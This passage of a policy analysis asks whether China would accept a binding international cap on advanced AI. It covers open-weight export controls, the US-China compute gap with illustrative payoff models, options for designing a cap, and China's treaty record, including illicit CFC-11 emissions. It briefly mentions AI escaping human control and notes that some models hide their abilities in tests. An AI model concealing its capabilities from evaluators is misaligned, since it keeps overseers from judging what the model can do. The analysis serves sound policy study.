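The ministries left room for releases to continue. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases within a week of the announcement. It also said that officials had consulted leading companies beforehand and that the draft reflected many of their concerns. The outlet has a reason to calm the industry, but Moonshot's release in November is consistent with its account. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Thorbecke judged that Beijing was letting models flow out while making clear that it could stop them.

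According to Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to keep AI under human control, and called for countries to deal jointly with the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. This explanation may appeal to advocates of limits because the ministry cited human control to justify a measure with legal force, which China had hardly done for its earlier binding rules.

The draft is narrower than the explanation. Its rules on models depend on the data used in training, and Yuyuan Tantian says they apply whatever the model's size. A company could therefore publish a very powerful model trained on ordinary data, but could not send abroad a small one trained on state secrets. The draft also restricts only transfers abroad, so a company could keep training and using a model inside China that it was barred from exporting. A cap on superintelligence would instead have to restrict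 how powerful a model becomes, wherever its developer keeps it.

### Two readings of Beijing's tolerance

The favourable reading is partly right. If China's leaders had regarded K3 or R1 as strategic weapons, they could have kept the models from the public, as states do with weapon designs. Instead, they let foreigners, including the American government, download and study them. It is therefore hard to argue that Beijing has treated these models as the key to defeating the United States.

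But the leaders may have tolerated the releases because they thought these models were not very dangerous. Webster suggests that this was true of cyberattacks, citing a joint American and British assessment from summer 2026 that rated the top Chinese models well behind in hacking skills. K3.1 Pro was still released even though it was far better than K3 at exploiting software flaws, but Moonshot says it remains behind the best closed models. The government's permission for each release so far doesn't show that it would permit every future one.

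The releases also don't rule out a secret state programme. A government could let companies publish their commercial models and keep a better one for its own use. It might even expect to gain from the releases if foreign developers improved the public models for free.

Some evidence also supports the unfavourable reading. Nobody can supervise the users of a downloaded model, yet Beijing has allowed the release of a series of increasingly capable models. Its safeguards mostly apply within China. Webster thinks officials are confident that identity checks and surveillance would catch anyone who used an open model to organise dissent. If so, they have accepted a risk that falls largely on countries without such controls.

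Still, accepting that risk is different from being indifferent to AI getting out of control. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out, an American company had already been selling a model of about the same ability for two months. The release made that ability cheaper and removed the supplier's power to block a user, but it didn't create a new level of ability. An official could reasonably think the release added little danger and still consider a superintelligence intolerable.

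A government unwilling to accept binding limits would probably have allowed these open-weight releases about as readily as a willing one, so they barely change a 25 percent estimate of the chance that China's leadership would accept such limits. Permitting a release gains Chinese companies users at once and requires nothing from the United States. A mutual limit is a larger decision, in which Beijing has to weigh what Chinese companies would lose against what American companies would have to stop doing.

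A ban on open releases would be just as easy to misread, since Beijing might impose one because it had recognised the danger or because it wanted to keep its best models from rivals. The government's next decision about the developers would be better evidence of its motive. It would be limiting AI itself if it stopped them from building stronger models, but only keeping the technology for China if it gave them more chips.

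## What a shortage of computing power does to China's incentives

Chinese companies have far fewer AI chips than American ones. Advocates of a treaty argue that this should make China keener than the United States on a mutual cap, because a country that expects to lose a race should be glad to call it off. This argument doesn't depend on interpreting speeches, but it does assume that a cap would end the race rather than keep China behind.

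The shortage affects the estimate a reader should start from, before looking at any speeches or rules. It has no likelihood ratio because it isn't something China's leaders have said or done.

### The size of the gap

Nobody knows exactly how much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) China has, because companies rarely publish their holdings and smuggled chips go unreported. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that traces chips through customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing. Yam News, a Taiwanese site citing the same research, reported that the United States received 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026.

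China's share is about 18 percent by number of chips, because China relies more on weaker ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts its share by ownership at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but that estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. On those figures, China's total could be between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents. Trade records hint at the scale of smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese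 companies rent in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026.

Partly for these reasons, estimates of the American advantage range from about seven to ten times. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack (2026) used nine in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* started from ten.

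The gap between individual laboratories is narrower. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. This might make the American laboratory's research only 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of discovery.

### What China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would then be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

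The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese HBM. About 750,000 will use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 or so will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

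Export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can. Huawei tries to compensate by wiring thousands of chips together, which may work well for running models. Training on its chips has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, but the run failed even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

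These comparisons could understate China's position somewhat. Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon also make AI chips, and Huawei's software may improve quickly now that Chinese laboratories have few alternatives. But none of this comes close to closing a 25-fold gap in annual output.

### What Washington lets China buy

American policy on chip exports both loosened and tightened during 2026. Officials approved some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. However, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far.

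Beijing was also limiting imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Chinese officials were approving deliveries case by case. Each buyer's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

In November, Washington moved to stop companies based in China from renting advanced American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres abroad now need a licence to use these chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. Exporters also need licences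 to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers there. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. The effect of this requirement on China's supply of computing power is still unclear. SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled.

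### Why the weaker side might want a cap

PauseAI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argues that China should want a treaty if it guarantees that other nations will stop too. A small model shows when that would be true. Its numbers are illustrative and don't measure anything about either government.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth −50, and a catastrophe is worth −200 to both countries. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe and *w* the country's chance of winning if there isn't one. Racing is then worth

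−200*c* + (1 − *c*)(100*w* − 50(1 − *w*)).

Suppose also that a treaty is worth 20 if it holds, but there is a 10 percent chance that the rival breaks out and wins, which is worth −50. The treaty's expected value is then 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13.

If China has a 20 percent chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, racing is worth −10 + 0.95 × (20 − 40) = −29. China does much better with the treaty.

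| Country and situation | Chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Racing | Treaty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, far behind | 20% | 5% | −29 | 13 | Accept |
| China, level | 50% | 5% | About 14 | 13 | Narrowly refuse |
| China, level but more afraid | 50% | 20% | −20 | 13 | Accept |
| China, far behind, with a treaty that keeps it second | 20% | 5% | −29 | −32 | Refuse |
| United States, far ahead | 80% | 5% | 56.5 | 13 | Refuse |

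When China is far behind, it doesn't need to fear a catastrophe to prefer limits to racing. Even if *c* is zero, racing is worth −20, still far below 13. The argument appeals to advocates because it could persuade a Chinese leader who thinks that warnings about human extinction are nonsense.

In the bottom row, the United States is the country that refuses to sign, which is a problem for the compliance objection. It is also a problem for advocates of a treaty, because both countries must sign. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, each country signs only if its own chance of winning is below about 49.5 percent. The two countries' chances of winning add up to 100 percent, so at least one of them always refuses.

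The more a government fears catastrophe, the better its odds of winning can be before it refuses an agreement. If both governments put the risk at 10 percent, both would sign as long as neither had more than about a 58 percent chance of winning. If both put it at 20 percent, the stronger side would sign with up to a 77.5 percent chance. A side with an 80 percent chance would sign only if it put the risk above 21 percent. China's weakness can therefore make China willing to sign, but it makes the United States less willing unless Washington also fears catastrophe.

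### Testing the numbers

China's chance of winning may be better than its share of compute suggests. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the best public American models with a fraction of the chips, and China might also copy or steal what it lacks the compute to develop. Parrack warns that theft of model weights and research secrets could eliminate much of the American lead overnight. China's government could also pool its companies' chips in one project, which would narrow the gap with any single American laboratory.

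China's decision depends on how likely its leaders think they are to win. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who has frequent exchanges with officials, wrote in *China's AI Strategy* in 2025 that the balance still "slightly favours the US", with China close behind. A leader who agreed with Di might put China's chance of winning near 50 percent and refuse binding limits, however few chips Huawei produced.

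The value of winning is just as doubtful. In the model, the race is a contest for one enormous prize, which is how some Americans see it. The US treasury secretary said in April 2026 that if America didn't win in AI, "then it's game over". Di, by contrast, thinks AI may never become godlike. He wants China to sell cheap, useful AI to as many countries as possible, even at a loss at first.

For someone with Di's view, all the numbers are smaller. Suppose that winning is worth 20, losing is worth −10, and catastrophe is impossible. The treaty then prevents nothing and brings only inspections and delays, so suppose it is worth −5 if it holds. With a 20 percent chance of winning, racing is worth −4 and the treaty −5.5, so China narrowly refuses. The argument that China should accept a treaty because it is losing the race therefore persuades only leaders who think the stakes are very large.

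For the treaty to be worth more to them than racing, China's leaders also have to think that second place is bad. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, expects China's companies to match key technologies within a release cycle or two. If following closely were worth 15 to China instead of −50, because it could copy the leader cheaply and sell what it copied, racing would be worth about 20, slightly more than the treaty's 19.5.

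While China is far behind, it can tolerate a high risk of American cheating because it expects to lose a race anyway. It would accept the treaty in the top row of the table even if it saw almost a 70 percent chance that the United States would break out. If the two countries were equally likely to win the race, China would accept the same treaty only if it put that chance below 9 percent. Good verification would therefore matter much more if China were stronger.

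The model leaves out China's own opportunity to cheat. A country that could secretly continue while its rival stopped would find signing more attractive, so Washington can infer little about whether China would comply from its willingness to sign. China's shortage of chips would help deter cheating. If the United States kept its data centres intact and caught China cheating early, it could restart with several times as much compute as China. This deterrent would be much weaker if the treaty had required the United States to destroy its chips.

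### The fear of second place

The most questionable assumption is that a working treaty is worth 20 to China. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), an article in The Economist. The article adds that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made Chinese officials wary of deals that could slow China's development or keep it in second place.

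After the Opium Wars, Britain and other powers forced the "unequal treaties" on a weaker China. The treaties opened Chinese ports on foreign terms, gave Hong Kong to Britain, and exempted the powers' citizens from Chinese courts. Chinese schools and officials still teach the period as a national humiliation. A treaty that froze an American lead and sent American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be easy to describe in the same terms, even if Chinese inspectors had identical rights in the United States. China refused to join the 1963 nuclear test ban, before it had the bomb, which suggests that distrust of such treaties can decide policy.

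Suppose that being locked into second place is worth −30 in the model, nearly as bad as losing. The treaty is then worth 0.9 × (−30) − 0.1 × 50 = −32. Racing is worth −29, so China prefers to race even though it will probably lose, because racing gives it a chance of winning.

Small changes in the assumptions would reverse that refusal. If China's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 7 percent instead of 5, racing would be worth about −33 and they would accept second place. They would also accept if the locked-in treaty were worth −26 instead of −30. Zhao's point is a good reason to doubt that a weak China would sign whatever it was offered, but it doesn't show that Beijing would refuse every cap. His account concerns strategists as a group, and their distrust could also be a way to get better terms.

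American proposals often make Beijing's fear more reasonable. Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note, *Recursive Self-Denial*, says that those who want both slower frontier AI development and tighter controls think the United States can slow down only if something also slows China. In an essay about who will lead in AI in 2028, Anthropic urged democracies not to make it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* asks for "reciprocal Chinese restraint", but its title promises American readers the outcome Beijing fears.

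### How different caps would fall

Whether a cap locks China into second place depends on what it limits.

| What the cap limits | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute, frozen at present levels | Keeps its lead of seven times or more | Stays far behind in quantity |
| Total compute, with one ceiling for both | Has to switch off most of its chips, if the ceiling is low | Can grow up to the ceiling |
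| Single training runs, with a low cap | Stops new large models but can run many more small experiments | Stops new large models and has fewer chips for anything else |
| Single training runs, with a high cap | Gives up only its largest runs | Gives up almost nothing for now |
| What a model can do | Stops at the ceiling | Can catch up to the ceiling, but runs fewer copies |

A freeze on total compute would hurt China most, while an equal low ceiling would hurt the United States most. The United States would have little reason to scrap most of its data centres to reach a deal with a weaker rival. A compromise could let China build up to some fraction of the American total, but the two governments would have to negotiate the fraction, and anything short of parity would officially rank China second.

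The effect of a cap on single training runs depends heavily on how high it is set. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the computing speed that Scher and colleagues assume, Horinger could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under four hours, and 10²⁶ in about two weeks. A limit at either level would therefore rule out training runs that China and the United States can already carry out.

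A limit of 10²⁸, by contrast, would for now restrict only American companies. Colossus 2 could reach it in about 100 days, but Horinger would need almost four years, and probably longer in practice, given the trouble DeepSeek had training on Huawei's chips. Beijing could happily sign such a limit, so its signature would be weak evidence that it would accept one that constrained China.

Even a cap that treats every training run equally leaves the country with more chips ahead, because it can test more ideas for better algorithms and put more AI to work. Parrack considers a cap on the compute that companies use for research, but not on what they use to run finished models. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI and China has half a unit. The United States would then have 17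 times as much AI at work in its economy and armed forces.

Parrack uses this calculation to argue that the United States has room to slow down. This is a good response to the problem in the bottom row of the payoff table. With an 80 percent chance of winning, the leader would need a working treaty to be worth about 68, not 20, and a cap that preserved a 17-fold advantage might be worth that much to Washington. Parrack adds that accidents had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months through forced pauses and a cancelled release, so racing may be worth less than it seems. But a Chinese strategist could see the same calculation as proof that the cap would make China's inferiority permanent.

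A limit on capability would do the most to remove that objection, because both countries would end up with equally able models. It would also be the hardest to check, because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training and some models hide theirs in tests. A ban on AI that improves itself would have a similar appeal for China. It would prevent self-improvement from turning a small American lead into an unbeatable one, while leaving China free to catch up by other means.

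### Whether chips could be the price

If China resists a cap because it is in second place, the United States could offer it chips in return for accepting one. According to The Economist, Chinese officials already linked chips to AI safety at talks in Geneva in 2024, when they refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips.

The offer could be worth a great deal to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If China has about two million H100-equivalents today, such a sale would more than double its total. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that with chips of this generation, Chinese laboratories could build training clusters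 as capable as American ones at about 50 percent higher cost.

Both organisations present these figures as reasons not to sell, and without a treaty they may be right. Under a cap with inspections, the chips would go to sites that foreign inspectors could visit, and nobody could lawfully use them for a run above the limit. Having the chips would still make China more dangerous if it later broke the cap. Washington could reduce that risk by delivering the chips in stages and stopping if China blocked an inspection.

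It is less certain that Beijing wants American chips enough to accept a cap on AI in return. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in April 2025 Xi called for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. In 2026 his officials rationed imports of H200 chips that Washington had approved, which a government desperate for computing power would be unlikely to do. Beijing seems to have accepted a shortage now to build a domestic industry, and may have feared that Washington would cut off the supply once Chinese companies depended on it.

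This makes some kinds of relief more useful in a bargain than others. Access to rented chips in American-run data centres is the safest concession for Washington and the least valuable to Beijing, because Washington could cut it off in a day. Chipmaking machines are the riskiest for Washington and the most valuable to Beijing, because China could use them to make its own chips for years after an agreement collapsed. Finished chips fall in between. The MIRI draft follows the American preference, presuming approval for finished chips but letting either side block chipmaking equipment.

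A Chinese offer to accept a cap with inspections in exchange for chips would be strong evidence of willingness, because Beijing would be giving up freedom of action for access to chips that it could lose again. A demand for chips before any discussion is much weaker evidence, since a government with no interest in a cap would make the same demand.

### As Chinese chips improve

A stronger Chinese chip industry would raise China's chance of winning, which in the model gradually removes its reason to sign. Rhodium Group estimated how the gap might change under two American policies. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent compute through big American cloud firms. In the strict scenario, Washington ends the H200 licences and enforces its controls on smuggling and rentals.

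| American policy | US lead in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks an outcome between the two is most likely. The United States keeps its lead in every case, as it does in other forecasts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute will rise only from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. Epoch AI calculates that, even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. So if compute decides the race, China's incentive to accept a cap should last for the rest of the decade.

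But a treaty might last much longer than that. A Chinese leader who expects to be far behind in 2028 but level in 2040 could reasonably refuse limits now, unless self-improving AI seems likely to decide the contest before China catches up. Whether it will is also the main point of dispute in Washington, according to Rhodium Group. China should want a cap soon if self-improvement would turn the present gap into a decisive lead for whoever is ahead, but it can wait if progress stays gradual.

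Strict export controls make racing less attractive to China by keeping it behind. But they also make a treaty less valuable to China, because any American proposal looks like part of an effort to keep the country down. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would also speed up China's drive for self-reliance.

Waiting would also mean that the United States had to concede more to get a deal. When China has a 20 percent chance of winning, a treaty that keeps it second falls only about 3 points short of acceptable, so modest relief on chips would be enough for China to accept. When the odds are even, the same treaty falls about 51 points short, which is more than the difference between a treaty that locks China into second place and one that treats it as an equal. An American government that hoped to trade chips for a cap would therefore concede least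 while the gap is still wide.

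## How China has treated binding limits on other technologies

Nobody has offered China a binding limit on AI, but since 1963 other governments have pressed it to accept limits on dangerous technologies. It has refused some and signed others, and Chinese companies have broken at least one. These cases help separate the claims in the compliance objection, because a government refusing to sign is a different problem from a government signing and then cheating.

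| Limit | What it asked | Where China stood | What China wanted | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests except underground | A year from its first bomb | Total nuclear disarmament instead | Refused |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | Disputed | Means of verification | Joined in 1984 |
| Montreal Protocol | An end to gases that destroy the ozone layer | A growing industry that used them | Money and extra time | Joined in 1991; some firms cheated |
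| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No help to countries seeking the bomb | An established nuclear power | To keep its own weapons | Joined in 1992 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear explosions at all | Finishing a series of tests | Inspections that were harder to start | Signed in 1996, never ratified |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations, destruction, inspections | A small past programme | Japan's help in clearing old weapons | Ratified in 1997 |
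| South China Sea ruling, 2016 | Respect for Philippine rights at sea | Far stronger than the Philippines | Talks between the two countries | Rejected the ruling |
| Three-way nuclear arms limits | A cap on its arsenal | Well behind, but building fast | Deep American and Russian cuts first | Has refused so far |

### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been testing bombs in the open air for years when they agreed the 1963 test ban treaty, and China had not yet tested one. China called the treaty a fraud and proposed that every country destroy its nuclear weapons. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Its suspicion of the treaty had some basis, since President Kennedy hoped the ban would hold China back and had his negotiator sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against the Chinese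 programme.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a limit that would stop China before it gained a capability it wants. But China had no part in negotiating that treaty and no seat at the United Nations at the time, whereas it would have to help write any AI treaty that bound it.

China was also hostile to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let states that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons and forbade other members to acquire any. China could keep its own, but it denounced the treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992. By then, membership required little of China except that it stop helping other countries get the bomb. In 1996 it emerged that a Chinese state company had sold about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for machines that enrich uranium, to a laboratory in Pakistan. The United States did not impose sanctions because it found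 too little evidence that China's government had knowingly approved the sale. Under American pressure, China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear plants that were not under international inspection.

China kept testing nuclear weapons during the negotiations for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In those negotiations, it dropped its demand that the treaty allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. It also helped make inspections harder to start, by requiring that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council vote for an inspection before it could begin. China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996, began a moratorium the next day and signed the treaty that September.

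China has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. The treaty can't take effect without both, so nobody can yet use its inspections to settle an accusation of nuclear testing.

### The alleged test of 2020

In February 2026, an American official accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban. The Chinese foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests.

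The physical evidence is mostly inconclusive. The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. It can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these were far smaller, so the network's head said its data could not show the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that fits an explosion but could also fit an earthquake. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one part of the site taken before and after that day and saw no significant change, though a buried test might not leave a visible trace.

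Muffling makes small tests even harder to detect. Liang cites an American study that found a cavity in rock could make a blast look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton blast might look like 10 or 20 tons. The United States is still trying to improve its detection methods. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reported an underground experiment with conventional explosives that September.

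If the accusation is true, it is the most worrying item in China's record for an AI treaty, because the state itself would have cheated and concealed it. China would have gained only modestly, since explosions under 100 tons are useful for safety tests and some simple low-yield designs but can't replace a full testing programme. The evidence suggests that China has probably not gone back to large tests, which would have been much harder to hide. That is a narrower claim than the one made by China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), which praises the 30-year moratorium for "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

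CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that China was the first to suggest reciprocal visits to nuclear facilities. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), senior Chinese officials denied having proposed them. If China did open its weapons laboratories to Americans, that would be good evidence that it could also tolerate inspectors in a data centre.

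The dispute also shows why a limit needs an exact definition. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the test ban never defines a nuclear test, while Liang reports that the negotiators all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. A treaty that banned "superintelligence" without a measurable threshold would be open to the same dispute.

### A cap on nuclear weapons

China has several hundred nuclear warheads and is adding to them quickly, while the United States and Russia have several thousand each. The last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing* reported that the Trump administration thought a new agreement would be worthwhile only if it included China.

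Beijing has traditionally said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals first. In 2020 a senior Chinese official said that China would gladly join talks if the United States came down to China's level, though he had no reason to expect that it would. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. China has been more willing to accept limits on the use of nuclear weapons than on their number. It has promised since 1964 not to use them first, and in 2024 it agreed with Washington that humans should control the decision to use them.

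China's position on nuclear limits may have softened slightly. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set out no steps toward limits. Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand for deep cuts first, but an omission is weak evidence of a new policy. Trump told Fox News that China was willing to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing to do". If his account is accurate, Beijing has set a specific condition for stopping, though a very demanding one.

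### Chemical and biological weapons

The most intrusive inspections China has accepted are those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had to declare its past weapons programme and open military sites and civilian chemical plants to international inspectors, who have since made hundreds of visits. In return, it gained a legal claim on Japan, because the convention obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. China also lost fairly little security by giving up its own chemical weapons, because it had nuclear ones.

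Unlike the MIRI draft, the convention doesn't let China block a short-notice inspection on its own. Any member can demand an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote to stop it. China accepted this rule, which weakens the claim that Beijing would never agree to inspections it couldn't veto. However, no country demanded a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether China would let the inspectors in.

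The United States has said it can't certify China's full compliance, citing research at Chinese military institutes on drugs and toxins that could be used as weapons. China denies any violation. Routine inspections of declared plants do little to resolve the dispute, because it concerns laboratories that inspectors don't visit.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When China joined in 1984, it complained that the treaty lacked effective means of verification. The US government believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme before then and doubts that China fully ended it, while China says it never had one. Four decades later, outsiders still can't tell who is right. If a ban on superintelligence also had no inspections, Americans would be equally unsure whether China was complying, even if it was.

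### How Chinese firms broke the ozone treaty

The best-documented Chinese violation of a global ban concerns CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out such gases because they destroy the ozone layer. China stayed out until richer countries agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. It joined in 1991, got ten more years than rich countries to finish, and became the fund's largest recipient. Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026) gives the official total phased out since then as about 720,000 tonnes, more than half the total for all developing countries.

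Countries were supposed to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Old foam and refrigeration equipment would go on leaking it, but the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster. By 2013 it was falling more slowly instead. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American government's atmospheric science agency, explains how scientists found the cause:

1. Thirteen remote stations around the world measured how much CFC-11 was in the air. Because scientists knew how long the gas lasts, they could calculate how much the world was still emitting.
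2. Two stations in eastern Asia measured plumes of polluted air as they arrived. Scientists then used wind data to trace the plumes back to the regions they came from.

Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 per year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, according to Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces and made up at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody identified the source of the rest, because large parts of the world had no station close enough.

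Companies cheated to save money. In 2018 EIA, a London environmental group, reported that traders had told its investigators that most of China's foam industry still used CFC-11 because it was better and cheaper than the legal alternatives. The group found 18 companies using it in 10 provinces.

Beijing cracked down on foam makers while disputing how much CFC-11 they had used. Euronews (2018) carried a Reuters report that the environment ministry was sending inspectors across the country and asking local authorities to check every company involved in foam production. In May 2019, Hou (2019) quoted a centre under the same ministry as saying that legal foaming agents accounted for all the foam China had made.

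The ministry's own figures make that denial look weak. Inspectors checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018, found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten of them, and destroyed two illegal production sites. They seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas, on top of 84 tonnes from cases since 2010. The total, about 114 tonnes, is less than 2 percent of the extra CFC-11 that eastern China was releasing a year. EIA's *China’s first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases* reported that the first company to face criminal charges had used 850 tonnes in three years, more than seven times the total seized, and one of its employees received a ten-month sentence.

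Emissions nevertheless fell sharply, according to NOAA.

| Period | Eastern China (thousand tonnes of CFC-11 a year) | World |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2012, before the rise | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 56 ± 10 |
| From 2014 to 2017 (2018 for the world) | 15 ± 4 | 70 ± 10 |
| 2019 | 5 ± 1 | 52 ± 10 |

The drop in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China explains about 60 percent of the global drop, give or take 30 points. Emissions of two related gases, one used to make CFC-11 and the other usually produced alongside it, followed a similar pattern, which suggests that illegal production had declined. The decline took place during 2017 and 2018, so some of it may have happened before scientists made the problem public in May 2018. Outside pressure probably helped, but it may not explain the whole decline.

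Opponents of an AI treaty can cite this case as proof that China cheats, and supporters as proof that monitoring works. The known facts suggest that companies cheated, breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty, and there is no good evidence that Beijing ordered it. The central government had a real interest in stopping them once foreigners published the evidence. But its inspectors had missed or tolerated thousands of tonnes a year, and its public account was unreliable even while it was fixing the problem. A treaty partner should therefore rely on its own measurements, not Chinese reports.

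The correction also came too late to undo all the damage. NOAA estimates that the illegal production left about 75,000 extra tonnes in eastern China, mostly in foam that will slowly leak it. The global effect is small, and will probably add less than 2.5 percent to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere.

### Where correction has been slower

Later evidence on other gases is mixed. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a sustained decline in China's emissions of CFC-12, another banned gas. China has done much worse with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making a refrigerant.

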